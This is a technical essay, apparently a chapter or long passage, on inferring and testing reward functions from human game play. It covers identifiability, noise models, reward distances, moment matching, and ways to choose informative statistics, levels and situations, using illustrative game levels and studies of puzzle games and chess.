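Shaping leaves the final policy unchanged, but it affects training. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that, for several learning algorithms, adding shaping bonuses has the same effect on an agent's updates as changing its initial estimates of the action values. Halfway through training, an agent may therefore match human play under one reward but not under a shaped version of it.

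### Three explanations of the same 70%

Level A has a further ambiguity because we don't know β. Suppose again that a finish is worth 1 and each coin is worth w. The safe route is then worth 0.9 + 2w and the risky one 0.6 + 8w, so

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(0.3 − 6w))).

The safe share depends only on the product β(0.3 − 6w), which has to equal ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847. We can make a coin more valuable and still keep the share at 70% by raising β:

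| Value of a coin, w | Safe route | Risky route | Difference | β that gives 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.82 |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 4.71 |
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 14.1 |

With w = 0, players care only about finishing, and they choose the much worse route 30% of the time. With w = 0.04, 25 coins are worth as much as a finish. Players are far more sensitive to differences in value, but the routes are so close in value that they still choose the worse one 30% of the time. All three pairs give a completion rate of 0.81 and an average of 3.8 coins. No number of extra runs on level A can separate them, but a second level with different odds or coins can.

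Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. An agent that maximises any of these three rewards will always take the safe route, so a designer who only wants such an agent for level A can use any of them. Skalse and colleagues call this "ambiguity tolerance". A designer who wants to know how much players care about coins cannot treat the three rewards as interchangeable.

### Separating wants from mistakes

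The parameter β is a crude description of how imperfectly people pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could infer if we knew nothing about people's errors in advance. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The observer sees the policy p(R) perfectly, but does not see p or R.

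Every reward R can explain every policy, because there is always a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever R is. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward unless we restrict the planner.

An obvious response is that such a planner is absurd and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates something. A reward and a planner together generate the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Unfortunately, three absurd explanations are almost that simple:

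- The person wants nothing and follows the policy regardless.
- She wants exactly the action she takes in each state and never looks further ahead.
- She wants to avoid exactly those actions, but always picks the worst one available.

Each of these needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code.

Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. If a planner and a reward produce the observed policy, so does the reversed reward with a planner that flips its sign first. The flip adds almost nothing to the length of the program. On Level A, for example, we ruled out a reward for coins alone, but it gives a safe share of 70% at β = −0.14. A negative β describes players who want coins but do worse than chance at getting them.

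The final premise is that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of human error has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational, so some of this information can't come from the policy. If the premise is right, a preference for simple explanations favors the absurd ones over the reasonable one.

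Armstrong and Mindermann present this premise as a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. Their results about simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short. But the sign flip alone shows that simplicity doesn't settle what people want. Observing more levels doesn't separate the two explanations either, because they predict the same behaviour everywhere.

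### Assumptions about error and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They don't think this makes the task hopeless. People judge each other's aims all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

Logit choice with a positive β is one such assumption. It excludes the reversed explanation because it makes better actions more likely. Few people would dispute that players in most games do better than chance at getting what they want. Assuming a particular value of β, or that errors are random, is a much stronger claim. If errors are assumed to be random, a chess beginner who overlooks the same kind of attack in every game will seem to want to lose the piece.

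Researchers can instead build particular errors into the model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention models of people who dislike risk and of people who discount hyperbolically, meaning that they are most impatient over short delays. A more ambitious idea is to treat people's errors as the best use of limited thinking time. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

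Another option is to measure errors where the reward is known. A studio could pay testers for coins and finishes at a stated rate, see how often they choose the worse route, and use the result to estimate β for ordinary play. If β were 4.71, a 70% safe share on level A would imply w = 0.02. This works only if people make the same errors when they play for money as when they play for fun. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's errors and rewards in separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, found significant practical challenges.

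The studio can also ask players what they want. If players say they ignore the coins, that is evidence for w = 0 that no record of their routes could provide. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each can separate some rewards that the other can't. But answers contain errors too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

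### What other environments reveal

If we know β, we can often remove the ambiguity from shaping by watching people play under different conditions. Cao and colleagues consider two players who share a reward but have different discount factors or different probabilities for where each action leads. If the conditions differ in the right way, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant.

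This works because a shaping bonus cancels out only under the conditions it was designed for. Suppose a checkpoint has a potential of 1, and its bonus is designed for players with γ = 0.9. They receive 0.9 when they reach it and lose 1 a step later. Discounting reduces this loss to 0.9, so the two cancel. A less patient player with γ = 0.5 counts the loss as only 0.5 and gains 0.4 overall. She would take detours to reach the checkpoint, which would show that the bonus was part of the reward.

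Two environments are not always enough to identify the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if adding one shaping bonus to the original reward in the first environment and another in the second gives the same new reward. Cao and colleagues add that when the environments barely meet their condition for identification, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

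An investigator who can choose the environments freely may not need many. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh give a procedure in which the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. The procedure can't determine the reward's scale or zero point, but they regard this ambiguity as superficial.

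Game designers are well placed to use these results because they write the rules and can change a level's odds in an update, though they have much less control over players' patience. However, a level with a fixed number of moves may provide the necessary variation by itself. On the last move, players consider only the immediate reward and the value of the final position, while with twenty moves left they have to think ahead. Cao and colleagues prove that comparing choices at different times can identify the reward up to a constant, given some conditions on which states players can reach. The reward must stay the same throughout the level, and the investigator must know what the final position is worth.

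All of these theorems assume that people's rewards are the same in every environment. An event that doubles the coins might also attract players who like coins more, which would break this assumption.

Designers most need to know which reward is right when they want to predict the effect of a change. On level A, a reward of 1 for finishing fits the data as well as a reward of 0.9 for choosing the safe route and 0.6 for choosing the risky one. If an update makes the risky route as reliable as the safe one, players should split evenly under the first reward, but 70% should still take the safe route under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards can depend on outcomes and a change affects what an action leads to, then for any value, some reward fits the old environment perfectly and gives the action that average value in the new one.

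Wrong assumptions about players can also produce a wrong reward. Suppose players care only about finishing but believe that the risky route succeeds 70% of the time instead of 60%. They then value the safe route 0.2 more than the risky one and, if β = 4.24, take it 70% of the time. An investigator who knows β but uses the true odds would solve 0.3 − 6w = 0.2 and conclude that a coin is worth about 0.017, when it is worth nothing to these players.

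In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate show that many models of human choice can't guarantee an accurate reward if there is even a tiny error in the observed policy, the discount factor or the environment's rules. The inferred reward may still be accurate in a particular case. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the reward, but more accurate models reduced them.

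### Distances between rewards

Even if we knew the reward players have, subtracting it from a candidate reward would be a misleading way to compare them. Arora and Doshi explain that rewards on different scales can have the same optimal policy, while rewards that differ in only a few situations can lead to very different behaviour.

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) first adjusts each reward to remove any shaping bonuses. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over a chosen range of situations and actions. The distance between the rewards is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 if they differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

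STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between rewards that also ignores changes that preserve each action's average reward. It removes the ignored changes, puts the rewards on a common scale and measures the remaining difference. Two rewards at distance zero rank all policies in the game in the same order. On level A, the rewards with w = 0, 0.02 and 0.04 are at distance zero from each other, because under all three a policy is better the more often it takes the safe route. An investigator who doesn't know β therefore can't separate these three rewards with any amount of play on this level.

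Neither method can validate a reward against human play, because both need a second reward as a reference and players supply only behaviour. A researcher could infer a reference reward from that behaviour, but it would be no more certain than the inference that produced it. These distances are more useful in simulations where the researcher chose the true reward, such as Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's tests with grid agents. They can also show which candidate rewards differ enough to be worth testing against human data.

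### What a match or mismatch supports

Any failed match, like a large J, is evidence against the combination of the reward and its assumptions. On level A, any w above 0.05 makes the risky route better, so logit choice with a positive β can't produce a 70% safe share. We can reject rewards with w above 0.05 if we are confident that players know the odds and do better than chance.

A successful match supports a set of rewards, which an investigator can report along with the assumptions behind it. On level A, the set contains every w below 0.05, each with its own β. Suppose separate tests show that β is between 2 and 5. Then w must be between about −0.021 and 0.022, so we still can't say whether players like coins, dislike them or ignore them. Under these assumptions, though, they would not give up a guaranteed finish for 40 coins.

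## Choosing which statistics to match

On level A, a coin can be worth nothing, 0.02 of a finish or 0.04 of a finish, and in each case some β reproduces both human averages. To choose between these rewards, an investigator needs a statistic on which they disagree. A useful statistic has four properties:

- It changes when the reward changes. If it comes out the same under every candidate, it can't favour any of them.
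- It adds information that the other statistics lack. Otherwise it counts the same evidence twice.
- The investigator can measure it in the same way for people and agents. If not, a gap may come from the measurement.
- The human data determine it precisely. A difference between two rewards is no help if sampling noise is larger.

Once we know the completion rate on level A, mean coins adds nothing about the reward, because the share of safe runs determines both.

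An agent can match human completion rates while playing in a way that no person would, because completion rates mostly measure skill rather than style. Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues draw this distinction in *Winning Isn't Everything* (2019), which describes agents they built for playtesting at Electronic Arts. Skill is how efficiently an agent completes its task, and style is, more loosely, how a player engages with the game. They find skill much easier to define and measure. In *The Sims Mobile*, one of their test cases, players choose between careers and have no single goal, so a studio would also want to know which careers people pursue.

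### Comparable and precise measurements

Even a simple statistic like a pass rate can be calculated differently for people and agents. Roohi, Relas and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players*, divide 1 by the number of attempts each player needed to pass a level and average the results over players. For an agent, the natural pass rate is the share of its runs that succeed. Suppose everyone passes a level with probability 0.2 on each attempt and keeps trying until they pass. The share of successful attempts is 0.2, but the average of 1 divided by attempts is about 0.4, because each player who passes on the first attempt contributes a 1. An agent that played exactly like these people would seem half as successful. Roohi and colleagues fit a regression that predicts human pass rates from the agent's statistics, and this can correct for much of the difference.

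Move limits cause a similar problem. In *Lily's Garden*, most human attempts end at the level's move limit, though players can buy extra moves. Kristensen and colleagues let their agent continue for up to 100 moves, so its average number of moves isn't comparable with the human one. An investigator could cut off the agent's runs at the human limit before calculating any statistics. But letting the agent play past the limit shows the whole distribution of moves, including the part missing from the human data. *Statistical Modelling of Level Difficulty in Puzzle Games* (2021) raises the question of whether an agent must show a negative binomial distribution, a skewed distribution for counts, to qualify as human-like. Even if it must, that wouldn't be enough, because a much weaker player could have a distribution of the same shape with a higher average.

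The precision of an estimate depends on the statistic used as well as the number of players. On level A, a run's coin count shows which route the player took, whereas completion also depends on luck. An investigator therefore needs about eight times as many runs to estimate the share that take the safe route from completion as from coin counts.

Difficulty measures can be especially noisy. In *Difficulty Modelling in Mobile Puzzle Games*, Kristensen and Burelli (2024) measure difficulty by the average number of attempts per completion. In the first 500 levels of *Lily's Garden*, this average ranges from about one on easy levels to seven or more on hard ones, and some players need over 30 attempts. The distribution of attempts resembles a geometric distribution, which arises when every attempt has the same chance of success. If its mean is seven attempts, its standard deviation is about 6.5.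 The average from a playtest with 25 people would then have a standard error of 1.3 attempts, compared with 0.065 for 10,000 people.

### Feature expectations

One way to choose statistics is to list everything that players might care about. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of play. A policy's feature expectations are the average totals of these features over an episode, discounted in the same way as the reward. If the agent's totals differ from the human ones by Δ₁, …, Δₖ and the weights are θ₁, …, θₖ, the difference in return is

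θ₁Δ₁ + … + θₖΔₖ,

which is at most |θ₁||Δ₁| + … + |θₖ||Δₖ| in size. We can therefore limit the difference in return without knowing the weights, as long as we know how large they could be.

The bold agent from level A completes 1.5 percentage points fewer runs than people do and collects 0.3 more coins. If a finish is worth 1 and a coin is worth between -0.05 and 0.05, the agent's return under the players' reward is within 0.03 of theirs. If a coin could be worth as much as a finish, the difference could be as large as 0.315.

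This guarantee is useful to a designer who wants an agent to do as well as people by the people's own standards. The designer still can't tell from it what those standards are, because an agent whose totals match people's gets the same return as they do under any weights.

The guarantee also fails if the list leaves out something players value. Suppose the safe route on level A passes a side room with a page of the game's story, and people stop to read it in 60% of their safe runs, for an average of 0.42 pages per run. An agent rewarded only for finishes and coins has no reason to enter the room, but it can still match both human averages. If reading a page is worth half a finish to players, the agent earns 0.21 less per run than they do under their reward, even though the difference is zero when calculated from finishes and coins alone.

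Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, replace the list with a class of functions, such as those a neural network of a given size can compute. They look for the function in the class on which the agent and the demonstrator differ most. If the true reward belongs to the class, this largest gap limits how much the agent's return can differ from the demonstrator's.

The class can contain possible reward functions or possible action-value functions. If the gap is at most ε per step for every reward function in the class, the loss over an episode of T steps grows in proportion to εT. Comparing action values only in situations from the human record gives a weaker guarantee. The loss can then grow with εT², because an agent's mistakes compound when it plays alone. Statistics from complete runs therefore test the behaviour claim better than agreement with recorded choices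 does.

A larger class of functions is more likely to contain the players' reward, but with data from only a few players, a flexible function can find differences that are just noise.

### A second level

Level B is the same as level A except that the risky route yields only 4 coins. The safe route is now worth 0.3 − 2w more than the risky one, rather than 0.3 − 6w. The three explanations of the 70% on level A make different predictions here:

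| Value of a coin, w | β | Safe share, level A | Safe share, level B | Mean coins, level B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.82 | 70% | 70% | 2.60 |
| 0.02 | 4.71 | 70% | 77% | 2.45 |
| 0.04 | 14.1 | 70% | 96% | 2.09 |

Players who don't care about coins have no reason to respond to the change. For players with w = 0.04, the extra coins now fall far short of making up for the risk, so with their high β they choose the safe route almost every time.

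A sensitivity matrix shows in advance whether a set of statistics can separate the parameters. Each entry is the rate at which a statistic changes as one parameter increases and the others stay fixed. At w = 0.02 and β = 4.71, the rates are:

| Statistic | Per unit of β | Per 0.01 of w |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate, level A | +0.0113 | −0.0178 |
| Mean coins, level A | −0.227 | +0.356 |
| Completion rate, level B | +0.0137 | −0.0050 |

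The rank of the matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. On level A alone, the row for coins is −20 times the row for completion, so the rank is 1, but there are two parameters to estimate. If we raise β slightly and raise w by 0.0064 for each unit of β, the changes cancel in both statistics. They don't cancel on level B, so adding its completion rate brings the rank to 2. *Indirect Inference* (2019) gives the general condition that the matrix must have full column rank, meaning as many independent rows as parameters.

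A new level doesn't always help. Suppose its risky route had a success rate of 0.75 and yielded 5 coins. The route's disadvantage in completion and its advantage in coins would both be half as large as on level A, so all three explanations would predict a safe share of 60%, and the rank would still be 1.

In a real game, investigators have to estimate the matrix by changing each reward weight slightly, retraining the agent and recording how the statistics change. Training noise will make almost any estimated matrix appear to have full rank, so they should check that the changes in the statistics are larger than the differences between agents trained on the same reward.

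Full rank also doesn't guarantee precise estimates. Suppose people take the safe route 77% of the time on level B, and we can tell each run's route from its coin count. With 10,000 independent runs on each level, the standard error of w is about 0.0013. With 100, it is about 0.013, so we could barely tell w = 0.02 from zero. Both figures assume that w and β are the same on the two levels.

### Choosing statistics with an auxiliary model

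Econometricians faced the same choice when they began fitting models by simulation, and many picked a few means and variances without a systematic reason. Gallant and Tauchen (1996), in *Which Moments to Match?*, propose deriving the statistics from a second model, called the auxiliary model. It describes patterns in the data without explaining them, and its probabilities must be easy to calculate. A researcher who wanted to use their method on a reward function would take four steps:

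1. Fit the auxiliary model to the human data by maximum likelihood, which gives parameter estimates â.
2. Calculate its score, which is the derivative of the log probability of each observation with respect to each auxiliary parameter. At the best fit, the score averages zero over the human data.
3. Simulate play under a candidate reward with parameters θ, and average the same score over the simulated data, keeping â fixed:

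   m(θ) = (1/N) Σ ∂ ln f(yᵢ; â)/∂a.

4. Choose the θ that brings m(θ) closest to zero, using the inverse of the score's covariance matrix as the weights.

Suppose people on level A take the safe route 80% of the time after a failure and about 68% of the time after a success, which keeps their overall share at 70%. A simple auxiliary model predicts the route from a constant and whether the previous run failed. Its score has two entries. The constant's entry is the average difference between the actual and predicted safe choices, and the other is the same difference, counting only runs that follow a failure.

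An agent with the completion reward and β = 2.82 has no memory of earlier runs, so it takes the safe route 70% of the time whether or not the previous run failed. Its score for the constant is zero because its overall share matches the players'. Its score for previous failure is 0.19 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.019, because 19% of runs follow a failure and players take the safe route in 80% of those. With 1,000 players and ten runs each, this is about 10 standard errors from zero. The mismatch also shows that the model needs a way for failures to affect later choices.

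If the auxiliary model includes the true model as a special case, the estimates are as precise in large samples as maximum likelihood estimates. The method also takes fairly little computation, since the researcher fits the auxiliary model only once. The auxiliary model needs at least as many parameters as there are parameters of interest, but that may not be enough. Gallant and Tauchen give the example of a financial model with parameters that affect only the third and fourth moments of the data, which describe features such as how lopsided it is. An auxiliary model with normally distributed errors can't provide information about those moments. They once made this mistake by entering the wrong settings, and noticed only because the program searching for the best parameters behaved strangely.

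Gallant and Tauchen suggest flexible auxiliary models, including neural networks, for data that no standard model describes well. With enough terms, such a model can fit the data as closely as a researcher likes. However, there was no general theory at the time of how quickly researchers could add terms as the sample grew without making the usual standard errors and tests unreliable. They therefore warn against using too many terms and then relying on the standard results.

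*Indirect Inference*, a later paper, also recommends keeping the number of statistics small but disagrees with Gallant and Tauchen about how to choose them. They want the auxiliary model to describe the data closely, while the later paper argues that it only needs to provide statistics that are informative about the parameters of interest. In a game, adding the time of day to the auxiliary model might improve its fit without revealing anything about the value of coins. The later paper's criterion therefore seems more suitable for testing a particular reward, although a broad description of play is more likely to reveal an unexpected problem.

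A stock market study shows how much the choice of statistics can matter. Gallant, Hsieh and Tauchen fitted a standard model of changing volatility to 16,127 daily observations of a Standard and Poor's index from 1928 to 1987. They found overwhelming evidence against it. An altered version matched the statistics from a simpler auxiliary model but not those from a richer one, which included differences in how the market responds to rises and falls.

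### Predicting the difficulty of puzzle levels

Makers of mobile puzzle games can compare agents with very large numbers of players, and they often choose to match level difficulty. In *Human-Like Playtesting with Deep Learning*, Gudmundsson, Eisen and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network at the game company King to predict people's moves in *Candy Crush Saga* and *Candy Crush Soda Saga*. They then used it to predict the difficulty of new levels. Anghileri (2018) extended this approach in a master's thesis by training networks on different groups of players.

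*Comparative Analysis of GAT and BERT for Human-Like Playtesting* (Fragkedaki, Panagiotakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) continues this work at King. It compares two newer kinds of neural network with the older kind and reports that the newer ones perform better on challenging boards. It measures how often a model picks the same move as the player and how closely the model's performance on different levels correlates with players' success rates. All three King studies test imitation, not a reward function.

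Roohi and colleagues' reward function for agents playing *Angry Birds Dream Blast* gives bonuses for winning, clearing goals, opening locks and clicking near a valid match. It also includes an intrinsic reward for curiosity, a penalty for losing and a small penalty for every move. In the 2020 study, they trained a separate agent on each of 168 levels, which took an average of 60 hours per level. They gave the agents four times as many moves as people have, because otherwise the agents would rarely have won and would have learned slowly.

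The agent's pass rate alone predicted the human pass rate poorly, especially on later levels, where the agent rarely won within the human move limit. The researchers therefore fitted a regression with 16 statistics of the agent's play, including the number of moves left and the share of goals cleared. On levels left out of the fit, the regression's predictions were off by 11 percentage points on average.

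They also simulated a population of players who differed in skill, persistence and boredom, some of whom quit. This reduced the average error in the predicted churn rate from 0.87 to 0.61 percentage points but didn't improve the predicted pass rates. When they replaced the agent's difficulty estimates with human pass rates, the mean squared error for churn fell by a further 71%, so much of the remaining error came from the agent's play rather than the simulated population.

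Roohi and colleagues returned to the same data in 2021. The trained agent's pass rates had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the human pass rates. This measure compares only the order of the levels and equals 1 when the two orders match. On the five levels hardest for people, though, the agent passed only 0 to 0.6% of the time.

They then kept the reward function and added Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible sequences of moves before choosing one. The best version passed the same five levels between 15% and 60% of the time. These figures come from only 20 runs per level, but they show that the near-zero pass rates were mostly due to weak planning rather than the reward function.

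Using the trained agent's three best-correlated statistics instead of all 16 slightly increased the regression's mean squared error, from 0.0189 to 0.0204. When the researchers calculated two of the three from only the agent's most successful runs, the error fell to 0.0174, lower than with all 16. It fell further, to 0.0145, when they added statistics from tree search.

Kristensen and colleagues introduced the idea of using the best runs when they compared agents in *Lily's Garden* with about 900,000 players. For each level, they took the best 5% of the agent's runs, recorded the largest number of moves among them and divided it by the level's move limit. This number predicted how levels ranked by human completion rate better than the agent's average did. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that long runs depend more on luck, while the shortest runs reflect the minimum number of moves a level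 requires.

Kristensen and Burelli also trained a separate agent for each level. Each agent received 0.1 for each goal collected, 0.1 for each combination of power pieces and 0.8 for completing the level. It also gained 0.05 for each move left when it finished, or lost 0.05 for each move over the limit. This loss was capped at 0.8, so finishing 16 or more moves late cancelled the reward for completing the level. The researchers chose this reward to make the agents finish quickly, and they used the agents' results as inputs to models that predict human difficulty. The most accurate models combined these results with statistics from groups of players. This supports using the agents to help predict difficulty, but it doesn't show that players share their reward.

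### Ranking levels and matching pass rates

An agent's pass rates can put levels in the same order of difficulty as people's pass rates and still be far from them. Suppose people pass three levels 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, while an agent passes them 30%, 10% and 1% of the time. The Spearman correlation is 1, but the agent's pass rates are too low by an average of 36 percentage points. When levels are similar in difficulty, an agent's pass rates can be close to people's but in the wrong order. If people pass three levels 30%, 31% and 32% of the time and an agent passes them 32%, 31% and 30% of the time, the correlation is −1, although no rate is off by more than two points.

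A difficulty ranking is enough for a designer who wants to find the hardest tenth of the levels. An investigator learns much less about the reward from it, because a tight move limit or an awkward board makes a level hard for agents with very different goals. The rewards with w = 0.02 and w = 0.04 both predict that people complete level B more often than level A, so the ranking can't distinguish them. An investigator can distinguish them by completion rate, because they predict rates of 0.83 and 0.89 on level B.

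Kristensen and colleagues found that, of their trained agents, the least proficient had the highest correlation with human completion rates. The most proficient correlated less well than an agent that chose valid moves at random. They suggest that the most proficient agent had memorised some levels while still learning others. A random agent isn't pursuing any reward, so if it can rank levels more like people than a trained agent does, a human-like ranking is weak evidence that the reward is right.

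A large number of players can also make the correlation seem more precise than it is, because each level contributes only one point, however many people have played it. Kristensen and colleagues tested their agents on 20 levels that followed the training set and nine earlier ones. With 29 levels, the Spearman correlation between two unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of about 0.19. More players would make each level's completion rate more precise, but only more levels would reduce that standard deviation.

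### Held-out statistics

If an investigator uses a statistic to fit a reward, a later match on that statistic doesn't test the reward. For example, a designer might penalise an agent whenever its completion rate moves away from 0.81. If the agent then completes 81% of its runs, that shows the training worked, but it would have happened whether or not the reward reflected what players want. A test needs a result that could have come out differently, such as a prediction about a statistic not used in the fitting.

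We can choose w and β to match almost any pair of safe shares on levels A and B, so matching both does not yet test the reward function. If the shares are 70% and 77%, we get w = 0.02 and β = 4.71. These values predict a safe share of 62% on a third level, where the risky route yields 12 coins and everything else is the same. But suppose players value each of the first eight coins at 0.02 and any further coins at nothing. This reward fits levels A and B equally well but predicts 70% on the third level. We can therefore use the held-out share from the third level to check whether the value of a coin stays constant.

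A held-out statistic must add information beyond what was fitted. If we had fitted the completion rate, mean coins on level A would add no information. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues make a more informative comparison in their tactical game by checking metrics that their agents were not trained to match.

Holding out levels is different from holding out statistics. In the 2020 study, Roohi and colleagues repeatedly fitted their models to four-fifths of the levels and predicted pass and churn rates on the rest. They also predicted these rates for the last fifth of the game from the earlier levels, as a studio would have to do when adding new levels. On those last levels, the model with a simulated population predicted churn with a typical error of about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the simple regression. This is good evidence that the model can predict the same statistics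 on new levels, but it doesn't show whether the agent uses boosters as often as people do or makes similar moves.

Less obvious choices can also mean that the human data no longer provide an independent test. Kristensen and colleagues chose the best 5% of runs after seeing which percentage correlated most strongly with human completion rates, so that correlation is probably somewhat inflated. Data from *Angry Birds Dream Blast* provided an independent check on using only the best runs, with mixed results. Roohi and colleagues found that the best runs gave higher correlations for moves left and goals cleared, but the agent's pass rate worked best when they included every run.

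The same thing happens when we revise a reward after a failed test. If people take the safe route 70% of the time on the third level, we could match that figure exactly by limiting the number of coins that count. The third level would then be part of the fitting data, so we would need another level to test the new reward.

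## Choosing which situations and which players to compare

Completion rates and coin counts summarise whole runs. An investigator with full replays can also compare what people and agents do at particular points in play, but most of these points provide little evidence about the reward. Suppose a run on level A contains 200 decisions, and only one is the choice of route. In the other 199, the player runs along a corridor or jumps over a gap, which is the best action under any reward for finishing or for coins. A model that predicts those 199 decisions correctly and always gets the route wrong still matches people's decisions 99.5% of the time.

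The result also depends on whose runs the investigator includes. Players who quit early, or who share only their best moments, may leave very different records from other players.

### Situations that fit any sensible reward

Some moves are more or less forced. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained a chess program called Maia to predict human moves. They also measured the gap in quality between the best and second-best moves in each position. The larger this gap, the more often the human move was predicted by Maia, and also by Leela, a program that learned to win by playing against itself. When there is only one good move, it is often an obvious one, such as recapturing a piece. A player who wants to win and a player who wants an exciting game will both recapture, so we can't infer from the move which of these a player wants.

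Memorised openings are a different problem. A chess player who follows a known sequence may have settled on it years ago or copied it from a book, so we learn little from her fifth move about how she weighs the alternatives on the board. Her choice of opening might still reflect a taste for sharp positions, but ten memorised moves are evidence of only one choice.

In action games, most recorded frames are idle or routine. Jelley and colleagues sampled *Bleeding Edge* ten times per second, and even an efficient agent needs around ten seconds to reach a jumppad, so one choice of jumppad takes up about 100 frames.

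*CARL* (2025) measured something similar for a language model that answers questions by searching the web. Choosing the action again had almost no effect on the final reward in over half of the states, and a large effect in around 10%. This suggests that consequential decisions can be rare outside invented levels too, although web search is not a game and the proportions will vary.

A situation helps distinguish two candidate rewards if the rewards favour different actions and the player had the time and knowledge to choose between those actions. On level A, the safe route is better whether a coin is worth 0, 0.02 or 0.04 of a finish. On the earlier level where the risky route yields 12 coins, the safe route's advantage is 0.3 − 10w, which is 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 for the three values, so only the last reward favours the risky route. With the values of β that fit level A, the predicted rates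 of taking the safe route under the three rewards are 70%, 62% and 20%.

This comparison works only if players can see the coins before they choose, or remember them from earlier runs. Level B also separated the three rewards, but all three favour its safe route, so they differed only in how often people choose the worse option. The result from Level B therefore depends more on the choice rule.

### Ranking situations by disagreement

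Researchers who explain agents' behaviour to users have developed several ways to find important situations. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) calls a state critical if the agent strongly prefers a few actions to all others. One version selects states with low entropy, meaning the policy puts most of its probability on a few actions. Another selects states where acting randomly is much worse than acting optimally. The second version proved more reliable, because a policy can learn to vary its actions in ways that don't affect the game.

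Critical states are not necessarily informative about the reward. The edge of a pit is critical for any agent that wants to survive, whether it is after coins or the exit. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) comes closer to what we need by looking for states where action probabilities differ most between strategies. These turned out to be branching points, like the fork on level A, mostly just before the agents committed to one strategy.

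*I Don't Think So* (2021) finds states where two agents would act differently by running one agent and querying the other at every step for the action it would take. The agents then swap roles, because each visits different states. An investigator with human data can replace the running agent with recorded human play and query an agent for each candidate reward, so that the comparison includes only situations that people actually faced.

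The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Take situations from the human record, hiding what the players did next, and calculate each candidate's action values in them.
2. Remove situations where players lacked time or knowledge, using only information from before the choice.
3. Rank the remaining situations by how strongly the candidates disagree.
4. Fix the selection rule, including any thresholds, before looking at the human choices.
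5. Compare the candidates on the selected situations and on a random sample of the whole record.

For the third step, let a₁ and a₂ be the best actions under the two rewards. A simple measure of disagreement is the smaller of the two losses from taking the other reward's best action:

D(s) = min[Q₁(s, a₁) − Q₁(s, a₂), Q₂(s, a₂) − Q₂(s, a₁)].

The measure is zero when the same action is best under both rewards. For w = 0 and w = 0.04, it is 0 on level A and 0.1 on the 12-coin level. The two rewards must be on a common scale, which they are here because a finish is worth 1 under both. Shaping doesn't affect the measure.

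In a real game, the action values come from trained agents and contain errors, so two agents may disagree only because one of them is worse at the game. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to separate differences in ability from differences in preference. In their driving task, a car has to merge into an occupied lane, and it can either slow down and merge behind the other car or speed up and merge in front. They keep a disagreement only if it meets three conditions:

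- Both agents are confident in their choices.
- They value the current state about equally.
- After each has followed its own policy for a fixed number of steps, they value the states they have reached about equally.

If one agent ends up in a state it values much less, the likely cause is poor driving, not a different preference.

These conditions need hand-picked thresholds. They can also discard real disagreements, because a level full of coins may be worth more to an agent rewarded for collecting coins. Another check is to train two agents on each reward and drop the situations where agents with the same reward disagree.

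Fixing the rule in advance matters because many rules are reasonable. Suppose two rewards predict human choices equally well, and an investigator tries 20 independent ways of selecting situations. The chance that at least one shows a difference significant at the 5% level is 64%.

The random sample can reveal mistakes that all the candidate rewards share. For example, rewards that count only finishes and coins all score running past the story room on level A higher than entering it. Ranking situations by disagreement will therefore never select this one, no matter how often players enter the room.

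### Filters used for chess and Go

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did not rank positions by disagreement, but they did remove those they considered uninformative. They took games from Lichess and made nine test sets, one for each 100-point range of ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each set contains 10,000 games in which both players were in the same range. The researchers then applied three filters:

| What they removed | Reason |
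|---|---|
| Games with a minute or less per player | Players often care more about the clock than about good moves |
| The first 10 ply, or five moves by each player | Players have memorised most openings |
| Moves by a player with under 30 seconds left | Players may move at random |

About 500,000 positions remained in each set.

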